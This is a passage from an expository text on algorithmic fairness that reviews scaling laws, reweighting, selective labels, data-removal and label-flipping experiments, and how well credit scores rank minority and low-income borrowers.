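For more typical cases, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a scaling law, a formula for how error shrinks as data grow:

error of group g = σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of cases from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error that only more cases from the group can reduce, and the second is the error that more cases from any group can reduce. The last term, δ, is the error that remains with unlimited data. The constants σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups, and the exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms fall as cases are added.

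If a firm trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero because cases from other groups do not help. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model ignores it, σ is zero and only the total number of cases matters. A weighted sum with the same weights for every group but a different starting level for each falls in between. Estimating B's starting level requires cases from B, but cases from every group help estimate the weights.

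The law does not describe the single model in the certificate example. Its error for B stayed at 80 per cent while B's cases rose from 100 to 300, because the model could not represent B's pattern. The law also implies that adding cases from other groups never reduces a group's accuracy, but if the firm began with equal numbers and then added many more people from A, B's accuracy would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. Rolf and colleagues themselves found that removing one large study from a collection of skin images improved predictions for the rest.

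### The best mix

Suppose a firm can afford 1,000 records and wants the lowest average error over the whole population. From their law, Rolf and colleagues derive the best share of the training set for each group:

best share of group g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / the sum of this quantity over all groups

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. If σ² is the same for every group and p is 1, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. A minority of 10 per cent should then make up

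√0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 25 per cent

of the training set. The table shows why, with σ² set at 1,000 percentage points. It includes only the part of the error that depends on a group's own cases, since the mix does not affect the rest.

| Records from B | Records from A | Error for B | Error for A | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
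| 250 | 750 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each extra record from a group helps less than the one before. When the training set mirrors the population, one more record from B lowers B's error by about 0.1 points, while one more from A lowers A's by about 0.001. Although B has only a ninth as many members as A, an extra record from B lowers the population's average error nine times as much as one from A. So even a firm that cares only about overall accuracy should over-represent the minority. A firm that wants equal errors should use equal numbers of records from each group, though this raises the average error back to 2.0.

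The figure of 25 per cent depends heavily on the constants. The minority's best share rises to 50 per cent if σ² is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority, and falls to 12 per cent if p is 0.1. Most of the exponents that Rolf and colleagues estimated on five real datasets were below 0.25, and they differed between groups, which the formula does not allow for. The estimates were also unstable. The researchers used small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the mix that would minimise the larger of two groups' errors. Across ten trials at the largest sample size, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. Alloula and colleagues had the same difficulty with such curves and fitted straight lines instead. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a minority's best share can exceed its population share than for calculating that share.

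### Reweighting and worst-group training

A firm that can't get more records can make the existing ones count for more. Reweighting multiplies each person's error during training by

the group's share of the population / the group's share of the training set

If B makes up half of the applicants but only 10 per cent of the training set, its records get a weight of 5 and A's a weight of 0.56, so each record from B counts nine times as much as one from A. On average, the weighted total error is then the same as in a sample that mirrors the applicants.

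In the certificate example, reweighting has the same effect as training on equal numbers from each group. The pattern disappears, and the model gets about half of each group right. Reweighting changes which errors matter most in training, but it doesn't let the model express a second rule.

Reweighting does not supply missing information. If 100 people are each counted nine times, the result still depends on which 100 people were sampled. Suppose 900 records come from one group and 100 from another, and reweighting makes the groups count equally. If errors vary equally in the two groups, these 1,000 records estimate the average error only as precisely as 360 records from a balanced sample would. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights already match how much errors vary within each group, some other mix of records would give the same estimate on average with less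 variance.

The firm could also undersample, which means discarding members of the majority until the groups are the same size. This would leave 100 from A and 100 from B. Chatterji and colleagues prove that when the groups' inputs barely overlap, no method does substantially better than undersampling in the worst case, even though it discards data.

Worst-group training minimises the highest average error of any group, rather than the total error. For a simple model such as a weighted sum, it amounts to reweighting with automatically computed weights. In the certificate example, it would give everyone a score of 0.5, which makes the worst-off group's error as low as a single rule can.

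Both methods can fail in large neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit every training case perfectly. Once the training error is zero for every group, worst-group training has no worst group to improve, and reweighting has no effect because nine times zero is still zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The network classified 41.1 per cent of its worst group correctly under both ordinary and worst-group training. The researchers then penalised large weights strongly enough to stop the network fitting the training cases perfectly. Accuracy for the worst group was then 86.7 per cent with worst-group training, against 37.8 per cent with ordinary training, though overall accuracy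 was about 2 points lower. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) similarly found that the effect of reweighting faded as training went on, for most weights up to 256 to 1.

The large improvement in hair colour recognition shows that a method can make better use of examples that ordinary training underuses. But the training set already contained more than a thousand pictures of blond men, and such a method does not help a group with hardly any examples.

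### Enough cases, but untypical ones

Suppose the firm has plenty of records on group B, but 90 per cent of them are for certificate holders, although only half of B's applicants hold a certificate. The estimated success rates, 20 per cent for holders and 80 per cent for non-holders, are still right on average, though the firm has few records from which to estimate the second. It can reweight the records to restore the proper balance between holders and non-holders.

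Selection does more damage if it depends on something the firm did not record. Suppose 100 members of B apply with certificates, and 20 of them would do well. Good interviewers hire 25 of the 100, including 15 of the 20. The firm's files then show a success rate of 60 per cent among B's certificate holders, when the true rate among applicants is 20 per cent. A model trained on these files and used without the interviewers would recommend all 100, of whom 80 would do badly. Collecting more records in the same way would give the same 60 per cent. Reweighting by certificate would not help, because the error is in the success rate itself.

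The error here makes group B look better than it is, but a firm that recruited the group's weaker members would make the opposite error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the same problem with judges, who may see things in court that aren't in any model's inputs. Without further assumptions, the data may then give only a range for a model's performance.

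### Selective labels and the feedback loop

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

The standard correction for unrepresentative samples weights each case by one divided by its chance of entering the records, so someone with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this correction often fails under selective labels because some people have no chance of entering the records. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If nobody of a certain kind enters the records, there is no case to weight, so the model has to extrapolate from other people and may do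 so wrongly.

Decisions based on such a model can then prevent the missing data from being collected. Suppose the firm in the certificate example has only ever hired certificate holders. Its files cover 450 people from A, of whom 360 did well, and 50 from B, of whom 10 did. A model that can tell the groups apart predicts a success rate of 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so the firm stops hiring from B while still requiring the certificate from A. Half of B's applicants have no certificate, and 80 per cent of those without one would do well, but the firm has never hired any of these applicants. Because it now hires nobody from B, it gains no new evidence about the group, and retraining the model the next year leads to the same conclusion.

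An ordinary test on the firm's own files would not reveal the mistake, because the model is right for 80 per cent of each group in those files. Among all applicants, the firm's decisions are right for 80 per cent of A but only 50 per cent of B, because half of the B applicants it rejects would have done well. The 2025 review *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes research on real lending models in which tests on approved applicants also misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

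Retraining can even move a model further from the correct one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example of a lender whose applicants would all repay. The applicants differ in one input, which has one value for 90 per cent of them and another for the other 10 per cent. Since everyone would repay, the input should have no weight. But if the lender starts with a slight preference for the rarer value, it lends only to applicants who have it, and they all repay. Retraining on these loans then raises the input's weight to the maximum the model allows, and the other 90 per cent of applicants never get a loan.

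Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated the problem with American credit score data in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019). In the simulation, a new bank wants at least 70 per cent of its loans repaid. It first lends only to people with a credit score above some cutoff, then trains a model on their repayments and uses the model for all applicants. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank had collected. The rule selected Black and white applicants at equal rates, so it would have passed a check of selection rates alone. Lower starting cutoffs could produce rules close to the best possible.

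They also prove that a bank whose first rule is too strict can never reach the best rule if each new rule approves only people the previous rule approved. This happens when the training method changes a model only to correct mistakes on the bank's records and the model already fits those records perfectly.

A lender can avoid this problem by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. A bank could lend to everyone above its cutoff and to a random one in 20 of those below it, then count each loan from the second group 20 times in training. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender who explores in this way can learn the best rule from its own records. But some of the extra loans will default, which costs the bank money and may hurt the borrowers. If the chance of approval is very small, the estimates will also depend on a few cases with very large weights. The researchers note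 that releasing defendants at random would be unethical. An employer can explore more cheaply by interviewing a few of the applicants its model ranks low.

Methods that avoid exploration have to assume something about the people who were refused. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' predictions wherever the experts almost always agree. They tried this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The method is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but it turns any prejudice they share into label bias.

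Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume only a range for the repayment rate of refused applicants and train the model against the worst case in that range. The resulting model stays within a known distance of the one that complete data would give, and that distance shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the range. For a group that the lender has always refused, the range may have to run from 0 to 100 per cent.

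## Controlled experiments: changing the training data and measuring the gap

In theory, leaving people out of a training set does great harm in some conditions and none in others. Researchers can measure the effect in real records by altering a training set on purpose. They take a dataset that covers two groups, remove or change some of the training cases, train a model on the altered set, and test it on cases they have not touched. Since the researchers made the change themselves, they know what caused any new gap between the groups, which an audit of a finished model can't show.

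### More cases for everyone, or for one group

Chen and colleagues applied their division of error into noise, misfit and variance to three tasks. One was to predict from 1994 American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. These records, known as the Adult dataset, cover 32,561 people, a third of them women. Several of the experiments below also use them. The model had no data on sex, and it missed 45 per cent of the high-earning women and 39 per cent of the high-earning men.

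When Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 without changing the mix, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40 per cent. They estimated from the trend that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women but only 16 per cent of the men. They suggest that the inputs predict men's pay in these jobs better than women's, and that finer job categories might help.

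More cases did not always reduce errors. In another test, the researchers predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston from hospital staff's notes. White patients made up 71 per cent of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 per cent. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12 per cent for Hispanic patients to 30 per cent for those whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "other". The researchers estimated that more records would not reduce errors for cancer patients, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

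Chen and colleagues changed one group's share of the training data only in the third task, which was to predict the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Books by women accounted for 18 per cent of the reviews, and the average squared error was 0.36 for these reviews and 0.22 for the rest. The researchers then trained models on 1,939 reviews of men's books and a varying number of reviews of women's books, from a tenth as many to the same number. As that number rose, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. In this case the gap came from having too few examples, and more examples could close it without any new inputs.

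### Changing the mix at a fixed size

Adding reviews of women's books changes each group's share of the training data, but it also makes the training set bigger. Rolf and colleagues separated these effects by fixing the size of the training set and varying each group's share from 0 to 100 percent. They used the Adult data, records of online courses, book reviews, photographs of animals and vehicles, and images of skin lesions.

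The average error across the whole population rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the photographs in one image dataset, and when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20 per cent of the skin images in the other. It changed much less in the text and tabular datasets. At less extreme mixes, the average error was nearly flat in every dataset, even where the error for each group changed considerably.

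For the photographs, accuracy on a group depended almost entirely on the number of training examples from that group, whereas for the text and tables, examples from either group improved accuracy on it.

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. The researchers trained neural networks on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images were of women. Every set had the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

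Even with a split of 25 to 75, the average AUC for the smaller group was lower than with a balanced set. The drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it could still be small. A network trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as one trained only on men, and about as well on women as one trained only on women. The pattern held in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that the agencies that approve medical software should issue explicit recommendations on gender balance.

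Sex may be an unusual case, since a chest X-ray shows some of the anatomical differences between men and women. Alloula and colleagues divided datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments in many different ways. They took a model already trained on a random sample of each dataset and trained it further on 11 different mixes. For older patients' chest X-rays, it made no difference whether the further training used only older patients or none. But for skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10 per cent lower if the further training included no images from that source.

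They also tested the common beliefs that more data benefits groups that were rare in the earlier training, groups for which the model was initially least accurate, and groups with lopsided outcomes. None of these traits reliably predicted which groups would benefit. Differences in how the model represented the groups internally were a better predictor, as their theorem suggests. However, every group had appeared in the earlier training, so the lack of an effect for older patients doesn't show what would happen if the earlier training had included none.

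### Removing a group altogether

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the usual view in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, where they conclude that researchers have "overemphasized" underrepresentation in training data. They used seven datasets, one of them twice, and removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

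Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the predicted trait whom the model correctly identifies, or one minus the false negative rate. The gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, so a gap of 0.08 means that the disadvantaged group's rate is 8 percentage points lower. The main results for the five tabular datasets come from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The researchers used neural networks for the two sets of medical images. No model had group membership as an input.

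| Data and predicted trait | Disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of group's positive labels flipped | Proxy strength (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult: high income | Unmarried or divorced | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Compas: no reoffending | Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
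| Crime: low violent crime | Non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Folktables: employed | Non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| German: good credit risk | Aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays: disease | Women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Skin images: tumour | Very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

Removing 80 per cent of the group hardly changed the gap anywhere. Removing the whole group raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 for women in the Adult data and from 0.01 to 0.06 for women in the chest X-rays. These were the only two statistically significant increases. The gap narrowed for unmarried people.

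A group's share of the data can fall sharply while many cases remain. After the researchers removed 80 per cent of the women from the Adult data, well over 1,000 were left, which is enough to train a simple model with about a hundred inputs. The gap jumped only when they removed all the women. This may be because the Adult records list "husband" and "wife" as separate family roles, both associated with high income, and a model trained only on men can learn this association for husbands but not for wives.

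The narrower gap for unmarried people is probably less encouraging than it looks. In the Adult data, 45 per cent of married people have high incomes, compared with 7 per cent of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people will tend to predict high incomes, so it will correctly identify more of the unmarried high earners but also wrongly label more of the other unmarried people as high earners. The true positive rate counts only the correct identifications. Ceccon and colleagues also compared selection rates and a measure that counts both missed high earners and people wrongly labelled as high earners, and report the same broad trends.

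Some of the tests were also too small to detect a moderate effect. The German data cover 1,000 loans, and the researchers tested on a tenth of them. That test set had about 19 borrowers aged 25 or under, about 11 of them good risks, so misclassifying one good risk changes the group's true positive rate by about 9 percentage points. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.13 across repetitions, and the results for the crime data varied about as much. The results for Folktables, a more recent set of American census data, and Compas, a set of criminal records, varied less, so they are better evidence that leaving out a group can be harmless.

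### Wrong labels and strong proxies

Ceccon and colleagues also created label bias by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. In the Adult data, this meant relabelling high-income women as low-income. Flipping 20 per cent of these women's labels widened the gap to 0.21, as much as removing every woman from the training set. Flipping all of them widened it to 0.55. In the chest X-ray data, flipping 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, and flipping all of them widened it to 0.48.

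Flipping 20 per cent of the labels significantly widened the gap in four of the eight comparisons, and flipping all the labels did so in six. The two exceptions, Compas and Folktables, also have the weakest proxies for group membership. The researchers measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict group membership from the other inputs. This model's AUC (last column of the table) was below 0.7 for these two datasets and above 0.9 for the four with the largest gaps when every label was flipped.

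A model can learn from false labels to predict that members of one group rarely succeed, and still predict correctly for everyone else, if the inputs reveal who belongs to that group. When the inputs reveal little about group membership, the model can't confine the error to one group. In the Folktables data, the false labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups, which kept the gap small. Measuring only the gap would not show that the model wrongly classified more employed people in each group as not employed.

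*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that outline objects in images. Wrong outlines in one group's training data mostly harmed that group when the model could tell the groups apart, but could harm both groups when it couldn't.

When Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most closely correlated with group membership one by one, false labels widened the gap less. But in the more recent image-tracing experiments, training the model to suppress information about the group did no better than ordinary training and could equalise results by making them worse for the better-served group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show mathematically and on seven datasets that forcing a model to discard this information can even create new bias. Some of the information is necessary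 when the outcome really is more common in one group.

Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training set. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was smaller without the group. But the difference was more than twice its standard deviation only for unmarried people, whose removal narrowed the gap even when the labels were correct. For women in the Adult data, the difference was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The results therefore only weakly support excluding a group, though they are a good reason to check labels before collecting more.

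### The Data Bias Profile

A developer with only one dataset can't compare a faulty version with a clean one, so Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a summary of three numbers that anyone can calculate from the data at hand.

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. It is 0.36 for men and women in the Adult data (68 per cent minus 32).
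- **Separation difference** measures how much better a model ranks the advantaged group, as a possible sign of label bias.
- **Proxy strength** is the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other inputs.

The separation difference is the average of two gaps in AUC:

separation difference = [(AUC within A − AUC within D) + (AUC of A over D − AUC of D over A)] / 2

Here A is the advantaged group and D is the disadvantaged one. "AUC of A over D" is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case from A scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case from D.

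To test the profile, the researchers added each fault to the data in increasing amounts. In nearly every dataset, each of the profile's numbers rose when they added its own fault and stayed fairly level when they added the others. The main exception was Compas, where the separation difference hardly changed when they added false labels. The profile also helped predict whether a repair would work. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gap for marital status in the Adult data, where the proxies are strong, but had almost no effect for Folktables, where they are weak.

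However, the separation difference can't distinguish false labels from uninformative inputs. In the hiring example with 100 applicants from each group, every label was correct, but the scores were less informative for group B. The AUC was 0.79 within group A and 0.61 within group B, and both comparisons across the groups give 0.75, so the separation difference is (0.18 + 0)/2 = 0.09. An employer who took this as a sign of prejudiced reviews would look for the wrong remedy. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell faulty data from accurate data on groups that really differ. They present the profile as a prototype and don't specify how high a number is too high.

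### Adding cases from other hospitals

Developers who want more data on a group often have to get it from another source. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the effect of adding such data, using the records of intensive care patients at 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from one of the 12 hospitals, trained the model again and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

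| Patients' ethnic group | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 points | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 points | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 points | +1.2 | −3.4 |

The median addition of another hospital's data improved accuracy slightly, but a bad choice of hospital lowered it about as much as a good choice raised it. An increase in a group's share of the training set had no significant relationship with accuracy for that group. Adding only that group's patients from another hospital was no more reliable, and neither was choosing a hospital whose patients resembled the first hospital's.

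The change in accuracy did follow what Tan and colleagues call mean discrepancy, which is the difference between the share of patients the model expects to die and the share who do. It sets a ceiling:

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues recommend choosing additions to the training data that reduce the discrepancy between the predicted and actual death rates for the group in question. But part of the relationship between this discrepancy and the error rate is arithmetic. If 10 per cent of a group die and the model predicts death for 25 per cent, at least 15 per cent of its predictions must be wrong. When nearly all of a model's mistakes are in the same direction, the discrepancy and the error rate are almost equal.

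Calibrating the scores afterwards raised the gain for the "other" group from 6.1 to 8.7 points when combined with the best addition, but increased the loss from 3.4 to 13 points when combined with the worst.

Small numbers probably explain some of these swings. At one of the hospitals, only 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven of them. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) reports earlier work on these hospitals. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 33 points to 5 at one hospital, but raised it from 20 points to 45 at another, although overall AUC there improved slightly. Shen and colleagues attribute the unexpected result to the second hospital's small samples.

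Patients from another hospital also differ in more than ethnicity. They may have different illnesses and death rates. These experiments therefore test a common way of fixing underrepresentation more directly than underrepresentation itself. The large skin-image study in Rolf and colleagues' training data is a similar case. Its 7,401 images, out of 16,965 in the training set, all showed harmless lesions. Removing them raised the model's AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

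### Is underrepresentation overrated?

Larrazabal and colleagues and Ceccon and colleagues used the same public collection of chest X-rays, and both found that a network trained without images of women performed worse for women. Their conclusions seem to contradict each other, but they differ mainly in what they compared this result with. Larrazabal and colleagues compared it with the performance of a network trained on a balanced set, and treated any shortfall as a reason for regulators to act. Ceccon and colleagues considered a 5-point increase in the gap minor next to the 47 points that false labels could cause.

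The measures also differ. Larrazabal and colleagues evaluated each sex separately and kept the number of images constant. Ceccon and colleagues let the training set shrink as they removed women, and their network then detected slightly fewer of the sick patients of both sexes. A gap between groups doesn't include any loss they share, so it can understate the harm to the people left out of the training data.

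The type of data explains part of the disagreement. Each column of a table has a fixed meaning, such as years of schooling, and often has a similar relationship to the outcome in both groups. A network trained on images must learn which patterns of pixels matter, and these may differ between groups. But this is only a rough guide, since age made no difference in the chest X-rays that Alloula and colleagues used, and removing everyone with very dark skin hardly changed the gap in Ceccon and colleagues' skin images.

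Sample size explains more of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cases removed much of the gap in the Adult data. Ceccon and colleagues began with thousands of women in the same data, so they could discard most of them and still have enough that the number of cases didn't matter. It would matter for a small employer with 50 records on older workers.

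The claim that underrepresentation is overemphasised also rests on a narrow set of tests. Several of the datasets are old benchmarks that researchers use for convenience, and two of the eight comparisons come from a single 1994 census file. The main tabular results use logistic regression, which needs few examples. The researchers found similar trends with two more flexible types of model, but they didn't test the large pre-trained models that many developers now adapt to their own tasks.

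A bigger limitation is that the researchers shrank each group by sampling from it, so the people who remained were still typical of the group. None of these experiments reproduces the selective labels problem, which in theory is more harmful.

The comparison with label bias also depends on how much of each fault the experiments introduce. Flipping a fifth of a group's positive labels, always to its disadvantage, is a severe fault, and these experiments can't show how often real records are that bad. The finding that false labels are usually worse wouldn't help a developer whose labels are accurate but who has almost no cases from some group.

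Within those limits, the results give reason not to treat a group's share of the training set as a measure of fairness. A small share often did no harm, and raising it did not reliably help. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise reserving scarce, carefully labelled records on disadvantaged groups for testing, because extra training cases often bring little improvement. With only 11 creditworthy young borrowers in the test set, a lender could not tell whether its model was failing them.

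## Credit records: measuring how much a score reveals about different borrowers

American credit records affect most adults in the country and contain faults that nobody introduced deliberately, unlike the altered training sets in the experiments. Lenders use credit scores to decide whom to approve, and some landlords, insurers and employers use them too, so an uninformative score can harm a person beyond a single loan application.

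### From a credit file to a score

A credit bureau is a company that collects reports from lenders about their customers. Its file on a person covers their loans and credit cards, how much they owe and could still borrow, missed payments, court judgments over debts, and recent applications for credit. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) lists five features that determine most scores: the number of accounts, the length of the credit history, past defaults, the share of available credit in use, and the mix of account types. These features do not include income, which lenders check separately.

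To build a score, a company trains a model on old files. The label is usually whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the following two years. The model estimates each person's probability of default, p, and the company converts it to points:

score = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The constant b is negative, so safer borrowers get higher scores. Because of the logarithm, halving the odds of default always adds the same number of points, whether they fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 or from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100.

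A thin file has few accounts or few years of history. Almost everyone has one at the start of adult life, and so do new immigrants. Someone who rents, pays in cash and borrows from payday lenders may still have a thin file at 50, because records of those payments rarely reach the credit bureaus.

### Adults without a score

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending, published the latest official estimate of how many people have no credit record. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) also corrected the agency's widely cited older estimate, finding that it had counted nearly twice as many people without a credit record in 2010 as there really were.

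| Share of US adults | 2010, first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The agency's original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Adding them cut the count of adults without a record in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. But most of their files could not be scored, so the share of adults without a score fell only from 19.3 to 18.5 per cent.

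By 2020 the total had fallen to 12.5 per cent, or about 32 million people. Only 7 million of them had no record at all. Among the others, "stale" files, with no recent activity, were more common than files with too few accounts or too short a payment history.

The CFPB's original 2015 figures showed that 28 per cent of Black adults and 27 per cent of Hispanic adults had no score, compared with 16 per cent of white adults. Kambara and Luce leave a corrected breakdown by group to later work. Since the correction mostly moved people from one unscored category to the other, these combined figures may be more reliable than the separate ones. According to the CFPB's *New research report on the geography of credit invisibility*, over 90 per cent of people have a credit record by their mid-to-late twenties, so most people lack one only when they are young.

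### When there is no prediction at all

*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) uses the term algorithmic exclusion for failure or harm that arises from insufficient input data. This is different from underrepresentation in the training set, because a model trained on excellent data may still lack the information it needs about a particular applicant. For example, if a lender's model requires five years of formal income history, it can't evaluate someone who has lived on casual work. Since the model makes no prediction for that person, nobody can measure how accurate it would have been.

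An ordinary fairness audit can miss the disadvantage to a group whose members more often lack credit scores. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. Everyone in group A has a score, but only 60 people in group B do. The lender approves 60 per cent of those with scores in each group and no one without a score. An audit of the model's decisions on scored applicants would find equal approval rates, even though the lender approved 60 people from group A and 36 from group B.

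Statisticians often fill gaps in data with an average, or with values from similar people. This works when one fact is missing, but when a person has no credit file, there is nothing to match on. Tucker adds that many real systems, including some at companies linked to credit bureaus, return no prediction instead of filling the gaps.

People with less money are more likely to be missing from commercial data generally. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests covering 15 data brokers, companies that sell consumer profiles. According to co-author Sapiezynski (2024), better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate.

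Tucker proposes that fairness laws explicitly cover exclusion as well as bias, and that auditors count the people for whom a system returns no result. Counting them should be easy, since a computer can detect a missing input. A company might respond by producing a bad guess for everyone, but Tucker replies that an auditor can at least examine a bad guess. This is a good argument from the auditor's point of view, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the lender turns down because of the guess.

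### How well scores rank different borrowers

A borrower's score may not be informative. Blattner and Nelson measured how informative scores are for different groups. They used records from 2009 to 2017 on 50 million anonymised consumers from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, and linked them to property deeds, data on mortgage lenders, and a marketing database of names and addresses. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and put all minorities into one group. They classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

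Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, on mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants pose the selective labels problem, and many studies drop them. Blattner and Nelson instead looked at how applicants handled their other debts, since over 90 per cent had at least one other loan or card. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

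| Mortgage applicants | AUC of the credit score | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 13.7% |
| Minority | 0.805 | 19.5% |
| Higher income | 0.868 | 13.2% |
| Low income | 0.787 | 21.3% |

The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants and 9 per cent lower for low-income ones. The last column, one minus the AUC, gives a better idea of the size of these differences because it is the probability that the score puts a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter in the wrong order. This happens about 40 per cent more often when both belong to a minority than when neither does, and about 60 per cent more often for low-income applicants than for the rest.

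The method works only if default on other debts predicts mortgage default equally well in every group. Blattner and Nelson could check that the two kinds of default went together among approved applicants, but not among rejected ones, who may find it easier to keep up with a car loan because they have no mortgage to pay. The researchers also had to infer rejections from applicants taking out no new mortgage in the next nine months, so anyone who changed their mind counts as rejected. Still, leaving out the rejected applicants would probably have been worse, because the gaps in AUC tended to be smaller among approved borrowers and a study of them alone would have understated the problem.

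### Separate models and reweighting

Credit scores might be less accurate for minorities because the model fits the majority's pattern, or because the training set contains too few minority cases. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations by building their own scores from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9 per cent of whom were minorities. They used a logistic regression with 35 inputs and two more flexible machine learning methods with 219 inputs. Their scores resembled the commercial score and were also less accurate for minority and low-income applicants.

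They then tried training a separate model for each group, and reweighting the training data so that the groups counted equally. Neither change had much effect on the gap, whichever type of model they used. The model for non-minority applicants also did not get much worse when they cut its training set to the size of the minority one, which suggests that the training data included enough minority applicants.

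The reason seems to be that the same facts, such as missed payments, predict default in the same way for everyone. When Blattner and Nelson compared the separate models, they found that each relied on similar inputs, with similar effects. In that case, theory predicts that a group's share of the training set hardly matters, and here that held in hundreds of thousands of real records. But everyone in this test had a credit file and had applied for a mortgage, so the result doesn't extend to people on whom the credit bureaus have little or no data.

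### What thin files explain

If the models fit both groups and have enough cases, the remaining error is noise. Blattner and Nelson divide it into "data error", which better records could remove, and "irreducible error", which would remain even with ideal records.

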